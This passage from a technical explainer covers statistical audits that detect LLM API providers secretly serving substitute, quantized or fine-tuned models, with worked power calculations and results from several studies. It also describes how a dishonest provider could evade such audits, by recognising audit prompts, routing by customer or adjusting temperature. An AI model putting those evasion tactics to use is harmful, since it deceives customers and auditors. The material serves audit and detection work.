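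The Hamming MMD test follows a similar rule if the auditor collects more responses per prompt. Its expected distance is a sum of squared differences in token frequencies. Mixing multiplies each difference by $q$, so the distance shrinks as $q^2$. The noise in the estimate for one prompt shrinks in proportion to the number of responses, so the auditor needs $1/q^2$ times as many responses per prompt. If they keep the number of responses per prompt fixed and add prompts instead, the noise falls only with the square root of the number of prompts, which then has to grow as $1/q^4$, or 10,000 times for a rate of 10%. An auditor looking for rare substitution with this test should therefore use extra calls to repeat the same prompts.

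Uneven routing can raise or lower these figures. If $q(x)$ depends on the prompt, each prompt contributes its deviation multiplied by its routing probability, so substitution is harder to detect when it falls on prompts where the two models write alike. But suppose a provider substitutes on 30% of requests during the four busiest hours of the day and on none at other times. An auditor who tests only in those hours needs about a thirty-sixth as many requests as one who spreads them evenly over the day, because the substitution rate they encounter is 30% instead of 5%.

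Substitution is harder to detect when the provider routes by customer. A provider might substitute the model on every request from 10% of customers, rather than on 10% of everyone's requests. An auditor with a single account would then have a 90% chance of receiving responses only from the genuine model, and sending more requests from that account would not help.

### When a single response gives the substitute away

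The inverse-square rule applies when the evidence is a slight shift in many responses. Some substitutes are easier to catch because they occasionally write something that the claimed model would almost never write. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls such a response a tell. If a share $t$ of the substitute's responses are tells, the probability of seeing at least one in $n$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - q\,t)^n$$

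When $t$ is one half and the substitution rate $q$ is 10%, the auditor needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of a tell. At 5%, the auditor needs 119, about twice as many, because the number of requests grows as $1/q$.

This smaller audit requires the auditor to know that the genuine model almost never produces a tell. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over 59 requests, the genuine model can produce a tell in no more than about one in 1,200 responses. Confirming such a low rate takes a large reference sample. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 1,000 reference responses can support an audit of at most 16 requests, 3,000 can support 50, and 10,000 can support 166, even if none of the reference responses contains a tell. RUT in its standard form can't use this method. A response from the genuine model scores higher than all 100 reference responses about once in 101 prompts,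 so an audit of 100 prompts will typically include one such response by chance.

The researchers also measured how detection power depends on the substitution rate. They asked 17 models on OpenRouter for short random strings, such as sequences of digits, because models produce these with characteristic biases. They then mixed the stored responses of two models to imitate a gateway that substitutes another model on some requests. Each simulated audit used 80 requests and compared the rate of unusual responses with the genuine model's rate. Because this test allows for some unusual responses from an honest endpoint, it follows the inverse-square rule for small $q$.

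| Substitution rate | Average power |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.96 |

These averages somewhat overstate detection power because they leave out pairs that a preliminary check found too hard to tell apart. They cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed model and substitute. Many of the excluded pairs were close relatives, such as different sizes of Qwen3, and a provider who wants a cheaper substitute may well choose a close relative. *API-TAIL*, which also counts unusual responses, detected an earlier release of the claimed model in 9%, 33% and 73% of simulated audits at substitution rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, using 200 short responses per audit.

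Tells can also provide an estimate of the substitution rate. If the genuine model produces unusual responses 5% of the time, the substitute 65% of the time and the endpoint 23% of the time, the estimated rate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{0.23 - 0.05}{0.65 - 0.05} = 0.30$$

An auditor who doesn't know the substitute can replace 0.65 with 1, the highest possible value, which gives a lower bound of 0.19. In the OpenRouter simulations, true rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% gave average estimates of 11.0%, 20.4%, 30.3% and 50.1%, though estimates for individual pairs of models were typically off by about 4 percentage points. Miao and colleagues instead ask an endpoint to choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, then find the substitute and the rate that best explain its choices. Their method assumes a constant rate. Any estimate of the rate describes only the requests the auditor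 sent.

### How to read a power AUC

Power depends strongly on the substitution rate, so a single power figure means little without the rate. Zhu and colleagues therefore run 500 simulated audits at each of a range of rates from 0 to 1, with α set to 0.05, and record the share that flag the endpoint. Plotting these shares against the rate $q$ gives a power curve. The area under it, the power AUC, is the average power over all rates.

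A useless but correctly calibrated test flags 5% of endpoints at every rate, so its power AUC is 0.05. A perfect test would score 1. For scores in between, it helps to imagine a curve that stays at 0.05 up to some rate $q^*$ and then jumps to 1:

$$\text{power AUC} = 0.05\,q^* + (1 - q^*) = 1 - 0.95\,q^*$$

A score of 0.89 then corresponds to a $q^*$ between 11% and 12%. Such a test would detect a provider who substitutes on one request in eight, but not one who substitutes on one in ten.

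Real curves rise gradually. The table shows an idealised test whose score follows a bell curve and shifts in proportion to $q$. With 100 requests, this test detects total substitution 44% of the time.

| Requests | Power at q = 10% | Power at q = 25% | Power at q = 50% | Power at q = 100% | Power AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
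| 1,600 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 6,400 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Along the table's diagonals, halving the rate and quadrupling the number of requests leaves the power unchanged, consistent with the inverse-square rule. The table also shows that power AUC depends on the number of requests as well as on the test.

The test in the second row catches 91% of endpoints that substitute on every request, although its power AUC is only 0.46. A reader used to ROC AUC, where 0.5 is chance, could mistake that figure for failure. For a customer worried that a reseller has replaced the model altogether, the power at $q = 1$ is more relevant than the power AUC, which is more useful when a provider might substitute on any fraction of requests.

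Even for that purpose, power AUC is a crude summary because it weights every substitution rate equally. A provider trying to stay hidden will choose a low rate, where power is poor, and a high average can conceal this. Two tests with the same average can also differ in power at a given rate. If one test's power jumps from 0.05 to 1 at a rate of 50% and another's rises in a straight line from 0.05 to 1, both have a power AUC of 0.525, but at a rate of 30% the first has a power of 0.05 and the second about 0.34. Zhu and colleagues publish the full curves in an appendix, and an auditor interested in a particular rate should use those.

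Low scores are hard to interpret because tests differ in how often they flag the genuine model. In Zhu and colleagues' graphics-card comparisons, the Hamming MMD test flagged it in up to 14.2% of trials and the KS baseline almost never did. A power AUC of 0.14 could therefore reflect real detection if it came from the KS test, but only false alarms if it came from the Hamming test. Random error also affects the scores, since a true flag rate of 5% can come out as 3% or 7% in 500 simulated audits.

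### An experiment with randomized substitution

Cai and colleagues tested how well the Hamming MMD test detects a provider mixing responses from an 8-bit copy of a model with those from the original. They used stored responses from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and an 8-bit (INT8) copy of each. The models had continued 25 strings from multilingual Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens each at a temperature of 1. The researchers simulated 100 audits for substitution rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and calculated each p-value from 1,000 random shuffles.

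At 20% substitution, power fell to about 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate. The researchers conclude that randomized substitution defeats the test in this setting. They chose the 70B models because the test had some success with them. With smaller models, its power was below 0.2, and usually close to 0.05, even when the 8-bit copy answered every request.

The paper's notation makes this result easy to misread. Cai and colleagues define $p$ as the share of requests sent to the genuine model when they describe the attack, but as the share of responses from the 8-bit copy in the experiment. The test fails when the provider substitutes on 20% of requests. A reader who applied the first definition to the experiment would think it fails at 80%.

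Power should fall steeply, because at a substitution rate of 20% the expected Hamming distance is only 4% of its value at full substitution. If the test caught 91% of endpoints at full substitution, its power at 20% would be about 6% under a bell-curve approximation. The experiment couldn't distinguish 6% from 5% with only 100 simulated audits, so the result doesn't show that substitution at 20% is undetectable in principle. By the inverse-square rule, an auditor could recover the lost power with about 25 times as many responses per prompt, although that may cost more than the audit is worth.

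### Prompts that a provider can recognise

The calculations so far assume that the provider treats audit requests like any others. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that answers test questions it recognizes with the genuine model and handles ordinary traffic with a cheaper one. Published benchmarks are vulnerable to this because anyone can read their questions. Obvious questions such as "What model are you?" and the repeated prompts of the Hamming MMD test are also vulnerable.

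If the provider recognises a share $d$ of the audit requests and answers those honestly, the substitution rate in the audit falls from $q$ to $q(1-d)$, and the auditor needs $1/(1-d)^2$ times as many requests. That is four times as many if the provider recognises half of the audit requests, and a hundred times as many if it recognises 90%.

If the provider recognises all of the auditor's prompts and answers them with the claimed model, the null hypothesis is true for those prompts, even if other customers' requests go to a different model. The test's power then equals its false-alarm rate, and neither a better statistic nor a larger sample can raise it.

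This creates a trade-off between efficient prompts and inconspicuous ones. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gets its power from repeating one request for random strings many times. Miao and colleagues use five multiple-choice questions in an audit of 250 requests. They acknowledge that a reseller could inspect incoming prompts and send likely audit questions to the advertised model.

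Ordinary user prompts are harder for a provider to exempt from substitution. If audit requests look like customers' requests, the provider can't exempt them without also giving the genuine model to many customers, and each exemption costs money. The protection depends on how closely the prompts match the traffic the auditor cares about. A sample of casual conversations provides little evidence about a provider who substitutes only on long coding requests. Realistic wording also doesn't help if the provider can identify the auditor by their account.

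RUT uses ordinary prompts, but its resistance to a provider who knows the method remains untested. In Zhu and colleagues' mixture formula, the routing probability can depend on the prompt and on earlier requests, but their simulations send a fixed fraction of requests to the substitute. They also analyze two attacks theoretically in an appendix, but both alter the model's token probabilities, and neither involves a provider choosing which prompts to answer honestly. The published power figures therefore apply to a provider who substitutes at random.

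## Detecting quantized copies

A provider who quantizes a model changes nearly every weight, but only slightly. The copy keeps the original's architecture, training and habits of phrasing, and it usually picks the same next token. An auditor therefore has to detect a difference that is small on every prompt.

### What rounding does to next-token probabilities

Suppose a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, and the software replaces each weight with the nearest of several evenly spaced levels. Eight bits allow 256 levels, about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.302. Four bits allow only 16 levels, about 0.133 apart, so the same weight becomes 0.333. Real formats reduce the rounding error by rescaling small blocks of weights separately or by spacing the levels unevenly. For example, the 4-bit format nf4 has more levels where weights are common, and the 8-bit format FP8 has more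 near zero.

Each logit comes from a long series of sums over the weights. Some rounding errors push it up and others push it down, so they partly cancel. A small error remains, and it affects every prompt because the model always uses the rounded weights. The table applies invented errors of 0.1 to the three-token toy vocabulary, at a temperature of 1.

| Token | Original logit | Quantized logit | Original probability | Quantized probability |
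|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.9 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Token A is still the most likely token. An auditor who could only count how often A appears would need about 1,100 draws for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If A had started with a logit of 10, the same errors would have lowered its probability by only 0.003 percentage points. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from positions where several tokens have a substantial probability.

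*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) measured the effect on real models by giving the original and the copy the same random numbers for sampling. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B chose the same token as the original 92% of the time, and a copy with FP8 weights did so 97% of the time. An unmodified model matched itself 99% of the time, and numerical noise caused the remaining mismatches. At these rates, a 30-token response has two or three changed tokens if it comes from the 4-bit copy and about one if it comes from the FP8 copy. An auditor who sees only the text can't tell which tokens changed.

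Rounding errors from quantization tend to make the text slightly less probable, on average, under the original model. The average negative log probability of a token rose from about 0.51 to 0.56 with 4-bit weights and to 0.52 with FP8 weights. Individual tokens vary far more than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. If tokens were independent, an auditor would need roughly 2,200 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-bit copy, and between 14,000 and 55,000 for the FP8 copy. The FP8 range is wide because the published averages have only two decimal places. An audit with RUT collects at most 3,000 tokens, so it should usually detect 4-bit copies and miss 8-bit ones.

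### Why single responses and benchmark scores reveal so little

Cai and colleagues tried to train classifiers to recognise text from quantized models. For each of four models, including Qwen2-72B and a 70B Llama, they collected 10,000 training responses from the original and 10,000 from each of two 8-bit copies, one in FP8 and one in INT8 (8-bit integers). They trained four kinds of text classifier to tell each copy from its original. All 32 accuracies were between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of classifier easily tells different models apart.

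These results show that one response isn't enough to detect a quantized copy, but they don't rule out a small difference across many responses. With 1,000 test responses from each version, chance alone can shift the measured accuracy by two percentage points. A classifier with a true accuracy of 51% would therefore look like guesswork in this experiment, but an auditor who combined its verdicts on about 15,000 responses would have an 80% chance of detecting the copy.

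Benchmark scores were not much more helpful. FP8 lowered the score of Llama-3-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 78.2% to 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the FP8 copy scored higher than the original, at 33.2% against 29.6%. The most noticeable loss was on the MATH benchmark, where Llama-3-8B's score fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, but the original's score also varied by almost two points from run to run. Asking the models directly about their parameter count or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time, and they often refused or made up an answer.

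### RUT against 4-bit and 8-bit copies

Zhu and colleagues tested RUT on copies of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the power AUC of each test on WildChat prompts, with 100 API responses per audit.

| Copy | RUT | Hamming MMD | KS baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
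| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

RUT did best on all three 4-bit copies, narrowly on Llama and by a wide margin on Gemma. If a 4-bit copy answered every request, RUT would flag it in about 99% of audits for Llama and Mistral and about 83% for Gemma, based on a bell-curve approximation to the power curves.

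If the copy answered only one request in ten, the auditor would need about 3,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-bit Llama and about 9,000 for the 4-bit Gemma, by the same approximation. With 100 reference responses per prompt, the auditor would have to generate 300,000 to 900,000 responses locally.

RUT did no better than chance on the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, with a score of 0.049. Its score was a little higher on the 8-bit Llama, which it would detect in about a quarter of audits at full substitution. A provider serving 8-bit copies of these models would therefore usually pass an audit of this size, even without mixing in genuine responses.

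It isn't clear why quantized copies of Gemma are harder to detect than those of Llama. The three models differ in size and developer. Zhu and colleagues also don't name the quantization method, which could matter because two 4-bit formats can round the same weights quite differently.

### Code and mathematics

The researchers repeated the experiment with programming tasks from BigCodeBench and problems from the MATH benchmark.

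| Copy | Code: RUT | Code: Hamming MMD | Maths: RUT | Maths: Hamming MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.593 | 0.353 | 0.532 | 0.468 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.462 | 0.326 | 0.360 | 0.216 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.136 | 0.170 | 0.297 | 0.237 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.093 | 0.143 | 0.253 | 0.177 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.067 |

RUT's scores for all three 4-bit copies were lower on code and mathematics than on conversation. Gemma had the largest drop, from 0.392 on conversation to 0.136 on code. By the bell-curve approximation, an auditor would need almost seven times as many coding prompts as conversational ones for the same statistical power. One plausible reason is that the first 30 tokens of a coding answer are often a stock opening that varies little. If both versions write the same opening, the prompt contributes a random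 rank.

By contrast, RUT's score for the 8-bit Llama nearly doubled on mathematics, to 0.253. This looks like a real difference, because the KS baseline, which almost never gives false positives, scored 0.118 on the same copy.

### Where the Hamming MMD test scores higher

In the RUT paper's tables, RUT scored higher than the Hamming MMD test in 10 of the 18 combinations of copy and prompt type and lower in 8. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that RUT beat both other tests in every setting. For code and mathematics, the table shows that RUT won six of the eight cases in which detection was feasible, but the text gives seven.

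Seven of the eight cases where the Hamming test led involve 8-bit copies, and those leads may reflect false alarms. When unmodified models ran on a different graphics card, the test flagged Llama in 14.2% of trials, Mistral in 13.8% and Gemma in 8.4%. On WildChat, its score of 0.090 for the 8-bit Mistral is below the 13.8% flag rate for the unmodified Mistral.

The comparison is rough because the graphics-card figures are plain flag rates, while the quantization figures are averages over substitution rates. Under the bell-curve approximation, a power AUC of 0.090 means the Hamming test flags about 14% of audits when the 8-bit Mistral answers every request, which matches the graphics-card rate. For the 8-bit Llama, the estimate is about 32%, more than twice the graphics-card rate, so some of that lead is probably real.

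The Hamming test scored only 0.043 on the 8-bit Gemma, so it isn't oversensitive in every case. But if changing the graphics card triggers the test as often as an 8-bit copy does, an auditor can't tell from a flag which of the two caused it.

The Hamming test's remaining lead over RUT, on the 4-bit Gemma with coding prompts, is harder to dismiss. The Hamming test scored 0.170 there, twice its graphics-card rate for Gemma, while RUT scored 0.136.

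### Why published detection rates disagree

Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% for the Hamming MMD test, with an average of ten responses per prompt. Cai and colleagues used the same prompt type, response length and temperature, but with smaller models, and the test's power stayed below 20%.

The two figures measure different things. The 77.4% is a median over four changes, so it isn't a detection rate for quantized copies alone. The changes were 4-bit weights (nf4), 8-bit weights (int8), 16-bit weights (fp16) and watermarking, which adjusts token probabilities so that the provider can later recognise its own text. The test was much weaker on fp16 than on the other changes. This matters little in practice, because developers usually release 16-bit weights, and Gao and colleagues counted fp16 as a change only because their reference copy used 32 bits.

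Much of the disagreement comes from the precision of the copies tested. Cai and colleagues tested only 8-bit copies in this experiment, and in Zhu and colleagues' results the Hamming test's score for Llama fell from 0.625 at 4 bits to 0.158 at 8 bits. A test's power will look higher when measured across several changes than against 8-bit copies alone.

Gao and colleagues describe the test as strong against int8 too, so precision isn't the whole explanation. Averaging over models may explain some of the rest. Gao and colleagues used five models, including the two 70B versions of Llama on which Cai and colleagues had some success. If the test flagged those two every time and the three smaller models 15% of the time, the average would still be 49%.

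Cai and colleagues' results don't establish that larger models are easier to audit, because the larger models they tested both came from the Llama 3 series, which may be unusually sensitive to rounding. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model was the easiest to detect when quantized to 4 bits, and the largest was the hardest.

Sample size may also matter. Cai and colleagues don't give the number of responses per prompt in the main text, so it is hard to tell whether they had as much data as Gao and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues gave the Hamming test fewer and shorter responses than Gao and colleagues did, and weakened the test further by comparing characters rather than tokens.

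Temperature can't explain the gap between Gao and Cai, but it complicates comparisons with Zhu and colleagues, who used 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes small logit errors easier to detect where two tokens are nearly tied and harder to detect where one is well ahead. In a choice between two tokens whose logits differ by 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves the number of draws needed to detect a small error. If the logits differ by 4, the same change multiplies that number by 13. The net effect depends on how often the model's top tokens are nearly tied.

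Evidence from larger commercial models is less direct. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models on OpenRouter for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and argued that quantization disturbs the probabilities these questions sample. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the same model served by two providers differed by a median of 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for two different models. The gap between providers could reflect quantization, but providers also differ in hardware and software, and the study didn't compare an original with a quantized copy under controlled conditions.

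### What a shared random seed adds

All of these text-only tests must detect a small change among random draws. A provider can remove most of that randomness by letting the auditor set the seed, a number that determines which "random" numbers the sampler uses. Token-DiFR, a method Karvonen and colleagues built on this idea, compares individual tokens rather than distributions.

It relies on a sampling procedure called the Gumbel-max trick, which many serving programs use. The software draws a random number $g_i$ for each token from a particular bell-like distribution, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logit. It then picks the token with the highest total:

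$$t = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Over many draws, each token wins in proportion to its softmax probability. But an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers and work out which token the reference model would have picked. With the toy logits from earlier, one set of draws at a temperature of 1 might look like this.

| Token | Random number | Reference total | Quantized total |
|---|---|---|---|
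| A | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The reference model picks A and the quantized copy picks B. An auditor with the seed knows that the reference model would have picked A here, but an auditor without the seed learns almost nothing from seeing B, because the reference model picks B 24% of the time.

A full check takes four steps.

1. The auditor sends a prompt and a seed, and the provider returns its response.
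2. The auditor runs the prompt and the whole response through the reference model in a single pass. This gives the reference logits at each position, based on the text the provider actually returned, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
3. At each position, the auditor subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. The result is 0 if the tokens agree and 0.1 in the example above. The auditor caps very large gaps so that a few of them don't dominate.
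4. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest setups.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 conversational prompts at temperature 1. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. It covers 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, where the provider keeps the original weights but rounds the intermediate results stored for earlier tokens. The "strict" columns count only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, and a score of 0.5 is chance level in every column.

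| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights: ROC AUC | 4-bit weights: strict | FP8 cache: ROC AUC | FP8 cache: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Three hundred tokens, the length of ten responses in a RUT audit, were nearly enough to separate the 4-bit copy from honest setups, and 1,000 were enough even at the strict setting. The paper contrasts these results with RUT's failure on 8-bit models, but the paper's own 8-bit detection figures are for the cache, not the weights. Rounding the weights to FP8 produced gaps similar to or slightly smaller than those from rounding the cache, so detecting it would probably take at least as many tokens.

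The shared seed accounts for much of this efficiency. When no seed is shared, the researchers suggest using cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the provider's tokens under the reference model. Detecting changes such as quantization this way takes about 5 to 10 times as many samples.

Cross-entropy is also easier to fool than Token-DiFR. The reference model gives a quantized copy's text a slightly lower probability than its own, and a provider can correct this by lowering the temperature a little. When the researchers did so, cross-entropy detection fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. They argue that RUT and the Hamming MMD test have the same weakness, but they demonstrated the attack only on cross-entropy. The attack could plausibly weaken RUT, because a lower temperature also makes the copy's tokens rank higher under the reference model. However, RUT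 examines the whole distribution of ranks rather than just an average.

A shared seed doesn't remove hardware noise. Unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 card matched the reference on an H200 card at 97% of positions, no better than the FP8 copy did. With Hugging Face's serving software, the unmodified model matched the reference at only 95% of positions. The researchers excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main honest baseline because those runs differed from the reference as much as runs with the 8-bit cache did. Another auditor might count that software as honest.

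Detection needs even fewer tokens if the provider cooperates further. In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the provider also returns a compressed record of the model's internal activations, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with a ROC AUC above 0.999. To produce a valid record, a cheating provider would have to run the genuine model as well, which defeats the purpose of quantizing. But the record doesn't prove that the genuine model wrote the text, because a provider can run any text through that model and return the activations.

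An auditor can still use Token-DiFR without a provider's cooperation at temperature zero, where the score doesn't depend on random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between the scores of a 16-bit copy and a copy with an FP8 cache. Silicon Flow advertised an FP8 copy, and its score was close to that of one. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of them used an older prompt template, so an auditor can't infer the precision of their weights from their scores. A dishonest provider could also pass this check by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

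## Detecting harmful and benign fine-tuning

Fine-tuning shifts a model's logits consistently towards whatever the training examples contain, whereas rounding errors from quantization shift them more or less at random. The examples may cover a single subject, and the auditor usually doesn't know which one, but can often detect the fine-tuning with prompts about other subjects.

### Why narrow training changes unrelated answers

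Training a language model on one subject alters weights that it uses for all subjects, because it doesn't have separate weights for each. The effect is easiest to see in the final layer, which receives a list of numbers, $r$, that summarises the text so far. The layer computes each token's logit by multiplying each number in $r$ by the corresponding weight for that token and adding up the products.

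Suppose the correct next token in a training example is A, and the model gives it a probability of $p_A$. One step of plain gradient descent adds $\eta(1-p_A)\,r_{\text{train}}$ to A's weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. On any other prompt, A's logit then changes by

$$\Delta z_A = \eta\,(1-p_A)\;r_{\text{train}}\cdot r_{\text{other}}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and $p_A = 0.2$, training on a code prompt with $r = (3, 1)$ raises A's logit by 0.08 on that prompt and by 0.04 on an encyclopedia prompt with $r = (1, 2)$. The second change would be zero only if the two $r$ vectors were perpendicular, which is unlikely to hold for every pair of prompts. The earlier layers also share their weights across prompts.

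Gao and colleagues measured this effect in Llama-3 8B. They fine-tuned all the weights of one version on 1,000 Wikipedia samples and of another on 1,000 code samples, both at a low learning rate (one millionth), and ran the Hamming MMD test with Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the training data (42 steps), the test had a power above 50% against both versions. It reached high power sooner against the Wikipedia version, so an auditor who suspects a particular kind of training data should include similar prompts.

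Under a normal approximation, a test's power falls from 50% to about 11% if the endpoint uses the fine-tuned copy for only half of its requests.

### RUT against fine-tuned copies

Zhu and colleagues tested RUT on copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on 500 samples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and separately on 500 from BeaverTails, which contains answers to harmful questions. Each run lasted five epochs of about 16 steps.

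They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $c$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. The number of columns in $B$, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Zhu and colleagues used a rank of 64, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ and $A$ together have about 3% as many entries as $W$.

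RUT detected the changes within the first epoch, and its power AUC rose with further training. It scored higher than the Hamming MMD test and the KS baseline for both models and both datasets. The experiment covers only two fairly small models and one learning rate, a hundred times higher than the one Gao and colleagues used, so it doesn't establish how much training an auditor can detect in general.

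### Logprob tracking

If an endpoint returns logprobs, the auditor can avoid most of the noise in sampled text. Chauvin and colleagues do this with a five-step method they call logprob tracking.

1. The auditor sends the prompt "x", asks for a single token of output with its logprobs, and repeats the request $N$ times.
2. The auditor does the same with the second source, which may be the same endpoint at a later date.
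3. APIs return only the leading candidates, so a token may be missing from some responses. The auditor fills each gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. For each token, the auditor averages the logprobs within each set. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

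   where $n$ is the number of different tokens and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$.

5. The auditor gets a p-value by shuffling the responses between the two sets, as in the Hamming MMD test.

In the toy model from the section on quantization, an auditor counting sampled tokens needed about 1,100 draws to detect the rounding. With logprobs, four requests might return these values.

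| Request | Logprob of A | Logprob of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before, first | −0.40 | −1.43 |
| Before, second | −0.42 | −1.39 |
| After, first | −0.46 | −1.28 |
| After, second | −0.48 | −1.26 |

The averages differ by 0.06 for A and 0.14 for B, so $S$ is 0.10. The other two ways of splitting the four requests into pairs give 0.025 and 0.005. Four requests are too few for a low p-value, but with ten requests on each side, a gap this clear would be very strong evidence.

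The choice of prompt matters little. In a comparison of 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, performed only about one percentage point better than the shortest. An auditor can therefore switch to a less conspicuous prompt if a provider starts storing its answers to "x". However, a one-token test misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner.

### How small a change the tests can detect

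Chauvin and colleagues created the TinyChange benchmark to compare tests on small changes. They applied it to five models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, making 58 altered versions of each. Some versions were fine-tuned, either fully or with LoRA, for between 1 and 512 steps, with one conversation per step. The training data was real conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what the models already write, which should make the fine-tuning hard to detect. For other versions, the researchers set a share of the weights to zero (pruning) or added random noise to all the weights.

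They compared logprob tracking with the Hamming MMD test and a small benchmark test. The benchmark test gives both models 100 algebra questions from MMLU and measures how much their accuracy differs on each question. All three tests used ten responses per prompt from each model.

| Test | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
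| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Hamming MMD | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one new response to each prompt every hour. Running a complete test on fresh responses every hour would cost 20 times as much, but the ratios between the tests' costs would stay the same.

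Logprob tracking's average lead over the MMLU test is small, and the intervals overlap, but the averages understate the difference in sensitivity because they include drastic changes that any test should detect. If reliable detection means a ROC AUC of at least 0.9, the Hamming test reliably detected pruning only when half of the weights were removed, compared with a sixteenth for the MMLU test and a thousandth or less for logprob tracking. Logprob tracking also detected full fine-tuning after a single step.

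The MMLU test did better than the earlier results on benchmark scores would suggest. One reason is that it compares accuracy question by question. A model that improves on one question and gets worse on another may keep the same total score, but both changes add to the test's statistic.

### Why LoRA was harder to detect

All three tests performed poorly on the LoRA versions. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small change LoRA made to the weights, which they measured as the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

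| Training steps | Distance with LoRA | Distance with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA changed the model about as much as one step of full fine-tuning.

The researchers attribute the gap to LoRA's limited rank, but this can explain only part of it. A low-rank correction captures only part of a full update, but the largest attention matrices in this model have 896 rows and columns, so the best correction of rank 8 keeps at least $\sqrt{8/896}$, or about 9%, of the full update's size. The rank limit therefore accounts for a factor of at most 11, while the distances after one step differ by a factor of 3,000. The gap is probably also due to the researchers applying LoRA only to the attention layers, and to LoRA normally starting with one of its two matrices at zero,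 which keeps the first few corrections very small.

The TinyChange experiments also used a learning rate of one millionth for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained their LoRA copies at a rate a hundred times higher, with 32 samples per step and a higher rank, and RUT detected them within about 16 steps. The TinyChange result therefore applies to brief, gentle LoRA training, and a provider who trains hard enough to noticeably change a model's behavior may be much easier to catch.

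### ROC AUC and power AUC are different scales

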